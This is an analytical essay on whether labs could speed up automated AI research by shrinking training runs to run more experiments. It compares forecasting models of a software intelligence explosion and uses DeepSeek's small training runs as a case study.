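Training runs don't have to grow with a laboratory's compute, because laboratories choose how large to make them. In the comments on Greenblatt and Lifland's article, Greenblatt suggested that automated researchers could settle on a smaller run and then do many experiments close to its size. In his example, a company aims for a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP when it could have trained at about 10²⁸. He estimated that giving up these roughly three orders of magnitude of training compute was equivalent to losing a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which he thought didn't seem that bad.

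The proposal also raises a question for defenders of the compute bottleneck. If a shortage of near-frontier experiments is holding back progress, they have to explain why a company wouldn't lower the frontier so that each experiment takes less compute. Davidson called lowering the frontier a plausible strategy and asked why a company wouldn't do it if progress could be 100 times faster at 10²⁶ FLOP than at 10²⁷. OpenAI seems to have made a milder choice of this kind when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

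### What a smaller run costs

A research budget of 10²⁸ FLOP, about a month's work for ten million H100 chips, is enough for 1,000 full-size experiments if the laboratory's training runs use 10²⁵ FLOP, but only one if they use 10²⁸. If experiments at 1% of full size are informative enough, the same budget allows 100,000 experiments for the smaller run size and 100 for the larger.

In exchange, the company would give up training compute. Greenblatt equates this loss to just over four years of progress, which implies that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about fivefold a year. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, the loss would be three years. Across Epoch AI's 80% interval, it ranges from under two years to ten.

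Whether the trade pays off depends on how much faster research goes with the smaller target. If we take the loss as 4.2 years and measure pace in years of ordinary progress per calendar year, then

time to catch up = 4.2 years / (pace with the small target − pace with the large target)

The AI researchers Forethought interviewed suggested that abundant automated labour might make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. If a company would progress at twice the ordinary pace with the large target and 20 times the ordinary pace with the small one, it would make up the loss in about 12 weeks. If the small target only raised the pace to four times the ordinary pace, catching up would take just over two years.

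Running 1,000 times as many experiments won't make research 1,000 times as fast, because many of them will overlap. The harshest penalty for parallel work that Greenblatt had heard of is an exponent of 0.4, which he thought came from studies of software engineering. If that exponent applied to experiments and nothing else limited research, progress would be about 16 times as fast. The company would then need less than four months to catch up with a rival progressing at the ordinary pace.

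This calculation assumes a constant pace, but improvements may get harder to find. In Jones's equation, multiplying research effort by 1,000 eventually makes methods 1,000^(λ/β) times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, where λ allows for duplicated work and β for the growing difficulty. If λ/β is exactly 1, the gain cancels the lost training compute. If it is 0.8, the lowest of the published central estimates, the gain is about 250-fold and the company never fully catches up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the ratio at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so the gain could be smaller or larger than the loss. That estimate is also an imperfect guide because it compares the efficiency of running models with the growth in staff rather than in experiments.

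In Greenblatt's scenario, the company would face a further delay before smaller training runs gave it better automated researchers. Its existing ones came from a run of about 10²⁸ FLOP, so a new model trained with 10²⁵ would be worse than them until methods had improved about 1,000-fold. At 20 times the ordinary pace, this would take about 11 weeks. Until then, the company could run more copies of its existing researchers as running costs fell.

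The reasoning so far treats the lost compute as gone for good. Greenblatt assumed instead that the company would still scale up as far as it could, and that developing its methods at a smaller size would lose it only part of the benefit. If the methods keep working in larger runs, four years is therefore closer to the worst case than to the expected loss.

### Fixed FLOP and fixed capability

"Freezing the frontier" can mean that a laboratory keeps the FLOP of its training runs fixed, so that better methods produce a more capable model each time. It can also mean that the laboratory keeps the model's capability fixed, so that better methods make each run smaller.

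The table shows both policies for a laboratory that starts with runs of 10²⁵ FLOP and has a research budget of 10²⁸ FLOP. The second column gives the compute that today's methods would need to produce an equally good model.

| Efficiency of methods | Fixed FLOP: equivalent compute with today's methods | Fixed FLOP: full-size experiments | Fixed capability: FLOP per run | Fixed capability: full-size experiments |
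|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| 10 times better | 10²⁶ | 1,000 | 10²⁴ | 10,000 |
| 100 times better | 10²⁷ | 1,000 | 10²³ | 100,000 |
| 1,000 times better | 10²⁸ | 1,000 | 10²² | 1,000,000 |

If the company fixes the FLOP of its training runs, it gets a one-time thousandfold increase in experiments when it lowers its target, and better methods don't increase the number further. Fixing capability instead means that every improvement in methods also lets it run more experiments.

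Whitfill and Wu's count of near-frontier experiments, K_res/K_tra, shows why. If A is the efficiency of methods, better software multiplies the effective compute of both the research budget and the training run by A:

(A × K_res) / (A × K_tra) = K_res / K_tra

A cancels because the laboratory uses each gain to train a better model, and experiments near that model's level need the gain too. Whitfill pointed out in a comment that laboratories don't have to train larger models. If a laboratory holds its target's effective compute at C, the count becomes A × K_res / C, which rises in proportion to A. He added that he needed to think more about it. Davidson agreed that a laboratory could train models of fixed capability with less and less compute, "at least for a while".

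Estimates of how fast the requirement falls vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, forecast that a year later developers would be able to match its score on a general index of ability with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That would let a laboratory run about 13 times as many experiments at that level on the same chips, or between 4 and 60 times as many across his 80% interval. Part of any such fall comes from developers learning from larger models, for example by training on their output. If every laboratory kept its largest training runs at a fixed size, that help would stop growing.

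Smaller runs also give results sooner. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about three days on 100,000 H100s. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, which could limit the pace of research however many chips are available. They say that more efficient training could shorten runs, but that it is unclear by how much.

### A weaker condition for an explosion

If experiments get cheaper as methods improve, a software intelligence explosion no longer requires labour and compute to be substitutes. In Whitfill and Wu's original model, better software increases the automated workforce but not the number of experiments. Leaving out duplicated work, the efficiency of methods grows according to

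dA/dt = A^φ × F(K_res, A × K_inf)

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, K_inf is the compute that runs automated researchers, and F is research effort. The exponent φ equals 1 − β. If labour and compute are complements, the fixed K_res caps F, and the proportional growth rate of A then follows A^(φ − 1). It rises only if φ is above 1, which is the implausible case of a negative β.

Davidson proposed a version in which better software also multiplies the number of experiments:

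dA/dt = A^φ × F(A × K_res, A × K_inf)

Whitfill and Wu assume that F has constant returns, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. We can therefore take A outside the brackets:

dA/dt = A^(φ + 1) × F(K_res, K_inf)

The growth rate now follows A^φ, so it rises whenever φ is above 0. The elasticity of substitution doesn't affect this condition, because the two inputs grow together, so neither becomes scarce relative to the other.

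Suppose φ is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. In the original model, when experiments are already the limiting factor, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, so the tenth takes about 23 years. In Davidson's version, each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, so all ten take 3.3 years in total. If only near-frontier experiments count, Davidson's version applies only while the laboratory holds capability fixed. Otherwise, A cancels and the number of experiments stops growing.

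Another commenter on Whitfill and Wu's work doubted that the two inputs would grow at the same rate. Experiments mostly use compute to train models, while automated researchers mostly use it to run them, and the commenter expected the efficiency of experiments to improve less over time. Someone else answered that if better algorithms help at both small and large scale, the compute needed for experiments that test changes to a model's design or data should fall at roughly the same rate as the compute needed for labour. The first commenter replied that the gap might also narrow if experiments shift from testing designs to producing data, which involves running models.

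Davidson then gave each kind of efficiency its own equation and its own φ, and Whitfill worked out when this version explodes. If labour and experiments are complements, the slower-growing efficiency limits the other. Ignoring duplicated work, both exponents must then be above 0 for an explosion, unless the exponent for labour is above 1, the same implausible case as before. If the inputs are substitutes, one exponent above 0 is enough. Whitfill said this changed his view, because whether the inputs are complements matters only if one kind of efficiency can explode and the other can't.

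*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* offers some evidence on the two rates. Its main estimate is that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a graduate-level science exam falls 3.2-fold a year, not counting improvements in hardware. Pooling this with three estimates of training efficiency lowers the rate to 2.5-fold, which suggests that experiments may gain efficiency more slowly. But the range for the pooled rate is 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold, and Epoch AI's best guess for training is tenfold a year, so experiments could instead gain efficiency faster.

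A more serious problem is that this kind of explosion multiplies researchers without making them any better. Davidson acknowledged that the explosion is in the efficiency of running AI, and suggested that a laboratory could later use its huge workforce to develop superintelligence, or train its very efficient algorithms with far more compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. For example, it expresses doubt that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

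In that paper's model, AI can do some share of research tasks and humans have to do the rest. If a laboratory froze its models at a level where they could do half the tasks, unlimited copies would raise research output to at most about six times what the human staff could produce alone. At 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. These figures use the paper's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks and leave out experiments. They suggest that a laboratory would lose much of the benefit if it froze capability before AI could do nearly all the research. The condition that φ be above 0 applies only once AI can do all of it.

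### Scaling up again

Small training runs help a laboratory build the most capable systems only if the methods still work when it returns to large runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that algorithms probably lose some of their quality as training grows, since what is good for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4. A laboratory that keeps its runs at a fixed size avoids this loss only until it scales up again, and then takes the whole loss at once.

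Suppose that methods developed at 10²⁵ FLOP are 1,000 times (three orders of magnitude) as efficient as the old ones, and that each tenfold increase in the size of the run removes a fifth of the remaining orders of magnitude. At 10²⁸ FLOP, the new methods would still be 34 times as efficient. If each increase removed half instead, they would be only 2.4 times as efficient. A rival training at full size could match that gain in about half a year of ordinary progress at Greenblatt's implied rate.

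The laboratory could limit the damage by scaling up in stages. One run at 10²⁶ FLOP and another at 10²⁷ would together use 11% as much compute as the final run and would reveal many failures. Researchers can also sometimes repair a method that fails. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a repair to hyper-connections, which widen the path that carries information from layer to layer. The method had shown promise, but training often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. The company solved this by restricting the numbers used to mix the signals, so that mixing can't amplify the signals from one layer to the next. It then used the repaired method in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

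Improvements that help only in large runs are harder to recover, because a laboratory that never trains at that size may not discover them. The Chinchilla correction, for example, made little difference in small runs. Once the laboratory scaled up, it would have to look for such improvements with the few large experiments it could run.

Competition may matter more than any of this. During a freeze, rivals can release models trained with up to 1,000 times as much compute, while a laboratory that holds capability fixed has no better model to sell. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei as saying that companies devote their efficiency gains to "training smarter models, limited only by the company's financial resources". A 2026 statement on the pace of AI development, which Clark reproduces on his website, describes intense competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow down unilaterally.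 That statement concerns slowing down for safety, whereas Greenblatt's company would shrink its runs to go faster. Even so, the company's models would look worse at first, and investors and customers would have to trust that it would catch up.

A company could more easily keep its training runs at a fixed size if it had a clear lead or could keep selling an older model while it did its research. It could also fix only the size of run that its research aims to improve, and still train an occasional large model for customers, though each large model would leave less compute for experiments.

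### DeepSeek's small training runs

DeepSeek is an example of a laboratory with little choice about the size of its training runs, because American export controls have limited its access to the best chips. Josephson points out that its DeepSeek-V3 model took less than a tenth as many chip-hours to train as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, even though the Llama model used more powerful chips. He credits DeepSeek's strong results to better algorithms, including a mixture-of-experts design, a more compact form of attention and less precise arithmetic where the model could tolerate it.

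He also notes that the most important of these innovations work best at large scale. DeepSeek-V3's training run was smaller than the leaders' runs but still large. DeepSeek's experience therefore supports the claim that a laboratory can progress without frontier-sized runs, but not the claim that it can do so with tiny ones.

DeepSeek's later models come closer to a test of training at fixed FLOP. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two models, Pro and the smaller Flash, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor to Flash. The table's compute figures for these three models come from a common rule of thumb for pretraining, six operations per active parameter for each token of data. Its figures for the other models are existing estimates.

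| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | – | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | – | – | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

Apart from V4-Pro, these models all used between 2.5 and 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest runs elsewhere grew about fivefold a year. The models still improved. In DeepSeek's own tests before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most benchmarks with about a third less compute. At the same stage, V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with less than half the compute. DeepSeek attributes part of this to better training data.

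DeepSeek also judged that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning. V4-Pro used about a fiftieth of the compute of Grok 4, the largest run of 2025. At the rate of progress implied by Greenblatt's figure, that should put it more than two years behind. The gap might be smaller because algorithms improve faster than he assumed, or because the leading models used less compute than Grok 4. But DeepSeek can also learn from its rivals' publications and products, whereas a leading laboratory that froze its runs would have nobody ahead of it to learn from.

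The small models also have weaknesses that average scores don't show. V4-Flash is weaker than V4-Pro on knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size, and on the most difficult agent tasks. V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on standard agent benchmarks, by DeepSeek's account, but remains behind much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. An automated AI researcher might need that kind of knowledge. DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash as a starting point for "continued scaling" and doesn't treat its small size as a strategy to keep.

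## How much do forecasts of AI progress change with the assumption?

Most forecasters who model automated AI research represent experiments by the amount of compute, without asking how large the experiments have to be. Whitfill and Wu's second model instead counts near-frontier experiments. This choice can determine whether a forecast shows progress speeding up or slowing down, but models that count near-frontier experiments don't always predict slower progress.

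### What the models count

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate a company that has just replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays fixed. They assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and compute, so extra labour always helps, but by less and less. They estimate a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would then happen in one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would.

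In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute keeps growing. The model separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The group's earlier forecast, for AI 2027, counted only labour. Adding experiment compute made its median date for superhuman AI programmers about a year later. With median settings, better taste alone can't keep progress accelerating once AI does all the research, because each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster.

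Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, thinks the progress it predicts may be slightly too slow. With his settings, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. He raises this to 30%, partly because a company with abundant labour could shift to research that needs less compute.

A forum post on automated research at constant compute assumes, like Davidson's version of Whitfill and Wu's model, that better methods make both chips and AI researchers more productive. Progress accelerates if these gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. According to the post, the most important unknown is how much AI researchers will improve with better methods, which nobody can measure yet. The post also argues that the elasticity of substitution doesn't settle whether progress accelerates, because even if extra labour can't speed up research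 this year, this year's discoveries could make the same chips more productive next year.

The table also includes a 2025 calculation by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and a 2026 model by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Model | What stands for experiments | Frontier scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Constant compute, with an adjustment for near-frontier experiments | Fixed | About 60% chance of over three years' progress in one |
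| AI Futures Project | Growing experiment compute | Grows, with no effect on the size of a useful experiment | Better taste alone sustains acceleration in 38% of simulations |
| Constant-compute forum post | Compute multiplied by software efficiency | Left out | Depends on an unmeasured quantity |
| Ho and Whitfill | Raw compute | Left out | Progress slows down on fixed hardware |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Raw compute | Fixed in the main calculation | No self-sustaining acceleration yet |
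| Whitfill and Wu, second model | Near-frontier experiments | Grows | Compute could be a major bottleneck |

### How much credit compute gets for past progress

Staff and compute both grew while AI methods improved. To forecast what automated researchers could do on fixed chips, someone has to decide how much of the past improvement to credit to each. Ho and Whitfill did this for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They estimated the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. This equals λ/β in Jones's equation, and if progress is steady,

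returns = g_A / (s × g_K + (1 − s) × g_L)

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the yearly growth rates of efficiency, compute and staff, in natural logarithms, and s is compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put g_A at 1.1 (about threefold a year), g_K at 1.3 (3.7-fold) and g_L at 0.85 (2.3-fold). They guess that s is between 0.59 and 0.75 and use a value of about two thirds, which gives returns of about 0.96.

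But when hardware is fixed and AI does all the labour, better software adds labour without adding compute. With an elasticity of 1, labour counts for only a third of research input, so the returns fall threefold, to about 0.32, and progress accelerates only if they are above 1. Ho and Whitfill also estimated the returns using the number of published papers as the research input. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the same threefold cut brings them all below 1.

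They warn that the data are poor. For example, OpenAI benefits from academic research, which its staff and compute figures don't include. If academic inputs grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true returns would be higher.

Ho and Whitfill count raw compute. The table applies their formula and growth rates to two other measures of experiments as well.

| Experimental input | Past growth | Returns before the hardware is fixed | Returns on fixed hardware |
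|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 3.7-fold a year | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Experiments at fixed capability | 11-fold a year | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Near-frontier experiments | None | 3.9 | 1.3 |

In the second row, the returns don't fall when hardware is fixed, because better software increases both the number of experiments and the number of researchers. In the third row, the returns fall by a factor of three but stay above 1.

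The moving-target view, which sceptics of an explosion usually rely on, therefore gives the only result here that predicts one. If the number of useful experiments didn't grow, growth in compute can't explain past progress, so all of it must have come from labour. Holding hardware fixed then removes nothing that progress depended on. If raw compute is what counts, much of the progress came from an input that will stop growing.

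In a later article for Epoch AI, Ho gave his personal best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year. That rate would raise the numbers in the last column to about 0.67, 0.86 and 2.7, but each would stay on the same side of 1.

But the third row assumes an elasticity of 1. Ho and Whitfill point out that if sustained progress needs growth in both inputs, research output eventually follows experimental compute, and the returns no longer matter. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity for near-frontier experiments was close to zero, which would be an extreme case of this. Counting near-frontier experiments therefore affects a forecast in two opposite ways. It attributes more past progress to labour, but it may also mean that labour can do less without more experiments.

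### How the adjustment changes two forecasts

Davidson and Houlden's forecast depends on a similar number, r, which measures the returns to labour when compute is fixed. They start from an estimate for computer vision and adjust it in several steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
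| Methods applied after pretraining have improved too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The fourth row reflects the moving-target view. Davidson and Houlden grant that growing compute has let researchers run more experiments the size of GPT-3. But they think experiments close in size to the leading models matter most, and the number of those hasn't risen. They therefore reduce r only from 4 to 3.

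Davidson and Houlden give labour and compute equal weights. If raw compute is what counts and OpenAI's recent growth rates are typical, r should fall from 4 to about 1.6 at this step, and later adjustments would bring it to about 0.6. If only near-frontier experiments count and their number never grew, this step wouldn't reduce r, and its final value would be 1.6 instead of about 0.6.

Davidson and Houlden let r range from a third of its median to three times it, which gives a chance of just under 60% that software progress accelerates at first. Moving the whole range to the lower median reduces that chance to about 30%, and moving it to the higher median raises it to about 70%. Using the higher median instead of the lower one therefore more than doubles the probability, though this is only a rough check because the growth rates come from one company and the starting estimate comes from a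 different field.

Cunningham and colleagues' result also changes with the assumption. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. They assume that efficiency and research input have both tripled each year, so the returns to research are 1. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

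Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with a newer model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and they think even that is probably an overestimate. They also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

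The threshold would fall to about 5% per point if we count near-frontier experiments and assume that their number hasn't grown. With two thirds of spending on compute, total research input would then have grown only 1.44-fold a year, and the returns to research would be 3. The 9% figure would be above this lower threshold, but it assumes that the staff's speed-up applied to all of research. If labour is only a third of research input, the gain is about 3% per point, which is below either threshold.

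### A comparison with 1,000 times the labour

These calculations assume an elasticity of 1. A lower elasticity makes a shortage of experiments much more damaging, as the speed-ceiling formula shows. Suppose a laboratory has fixed hardware, 1,000 times today's research labour and ten times today's software efficiency. Labour and experiments have equal weights, and ρ is −0.4, the manufacturing value that Forethought discusses. Today's number of useful experiments and pace of progress are both set to 1.

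If the laboratory uses the whole efficiency gain to train more capable models, the number of useful experiments stays at 1, and the pace is

[0.5 × 1^(−0.4) + 0.5 × 1,000^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) ≈ 4.9

If the laboratory instead freezes the frontier at a fixed capability, it can run ten times as many experiments, and the pace is

[0.5 × 10^(−0.4) + 0.5 × 1,000^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) ≈ 39

So the same chips and researchers produce progress about eight times as fast. The table also includes higher values of ρ and an intermediate case. In that case, larger experiments absorb half of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, and the number of experiments rises about 3.2-fold.

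| ρ | Frontier absorbs the whole gain | Frontier absorbs half | Frontier frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 14 | 39 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 26 | 60 |
| 0 | 32 | 56 | 100 |

Freezing the frontier has a smaller effect on progress when labour and experiments are easier to substitute for each other. It speeds up progress eightfold when ρ is −0.4, but about threefold when ρ is 0, where substitution is easier.

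The illustration keeps labour at 1,000, although more efficient software would probably also let the laboratory run more AI researchers. If labour rose to 10,000, the two paces at a ρ of −0.4 would be 5.3 and 49, so the extra researchers would hardly help a laboratory that ran no extra experiments.

The illustration also leaves out duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Davidson and Houlden's median settings for these effects are λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. With those values, and treating 4.9 and 39 as research effort, progress is only 1.5 times as fast as today for 4.9 and 5.1 times as fast for 39. These figures are speeds at one moment and don't show which laboratory has the better model.

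### If growth in training compute slows

On the moving-target view, slower growth in training runs could help research. In 2025, the number of near-frontier experiments the field could run fell by about 40%, because training runs grew faster than total compute. If training runs grew only twofold a year while total compute kept tripling, that number would rise by 50% a year. If a chip shortage slowed the growth of both to twofold a year, the number would hold steady instead of falling as it did in 2025.

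Under the eventual-scale view, the effect would be more mixed. If laboratories limited their largest runs but kept buying chips, they could still run more small and medium-sized experiments, and earlier results would remain useful. But they would wait longer for experiments close to the eventual scale. If that scale is 10²⁸ FLOP, the largest runs would reach it in about five years if they grew twofold a year, compared with just under three years at 3.5-fold. A chip shortage would also slow growth in smaller experiments.

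*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the more pessimistic assumption that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. The paper forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In its model, slower compute growth also slows the growth of time horizons.

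Progress could also slow because methods need larger runs to pay off, even if laboratories have plenty of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose T is 100 and A is 50, so capability is 5,000. Doubling A doubles capability to 10,000, but any further improvement in A adds nothing until T rises. If T then doubled to 200 and suitable algorithms were ready, capability would jump to 40,000. Automated researchers on fixed hardware would soon reach the limit in this model, however many experiments they ran.

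Davidson and Houlden allow for a milder version by reducing r from 3 to 1.7. One estimate found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months. Another, which held capability fixed and so didn't benefit from growing hardware, found a doubling every 16 months, so they multiply r by 9/16. They note that this may lower r slightly too much, because the hardware needed for a fixed capability shrinks over time, while a lab in an intelligence explosion would keep all its chips.

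Evidence from language models suggests a larger reduction. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's group found that algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. In logarithms, the small-scale rate is 44% of the frontier rate, lower than the 56% that Davidson and Houlden use. Using 44% instead would lower their median r from 1.2 to about 0.94, and progress would then slow over time instead of accelerating.

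But companies kept doing larger training runs, which may be why researchers found methods that suit large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute were limited for a long time, people or AI systems might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Economists call such a shift "directed technical change". If this happened, the past difference between small and large runs would overstate the slowdown.

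In February 2026, Ho noted in a piece for Epoch AI that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thought better data explained this more easily than methods whose benefits grow with scale, though the benefits of better data could also depend on scale. The improvement counts against the strictest version of the claim that progress needs ever larger training runs. It would also be expected under the moving-target view, because research compute grew quickly at companies such as OpenAI during that period.

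Ho still thinks compute bottlenecks will probably be strong, and estimates about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year. Davidson's range for a similar outcome was 10% to 40%, which includes Ho's estimate even though the two disagree about how much compute limits research.
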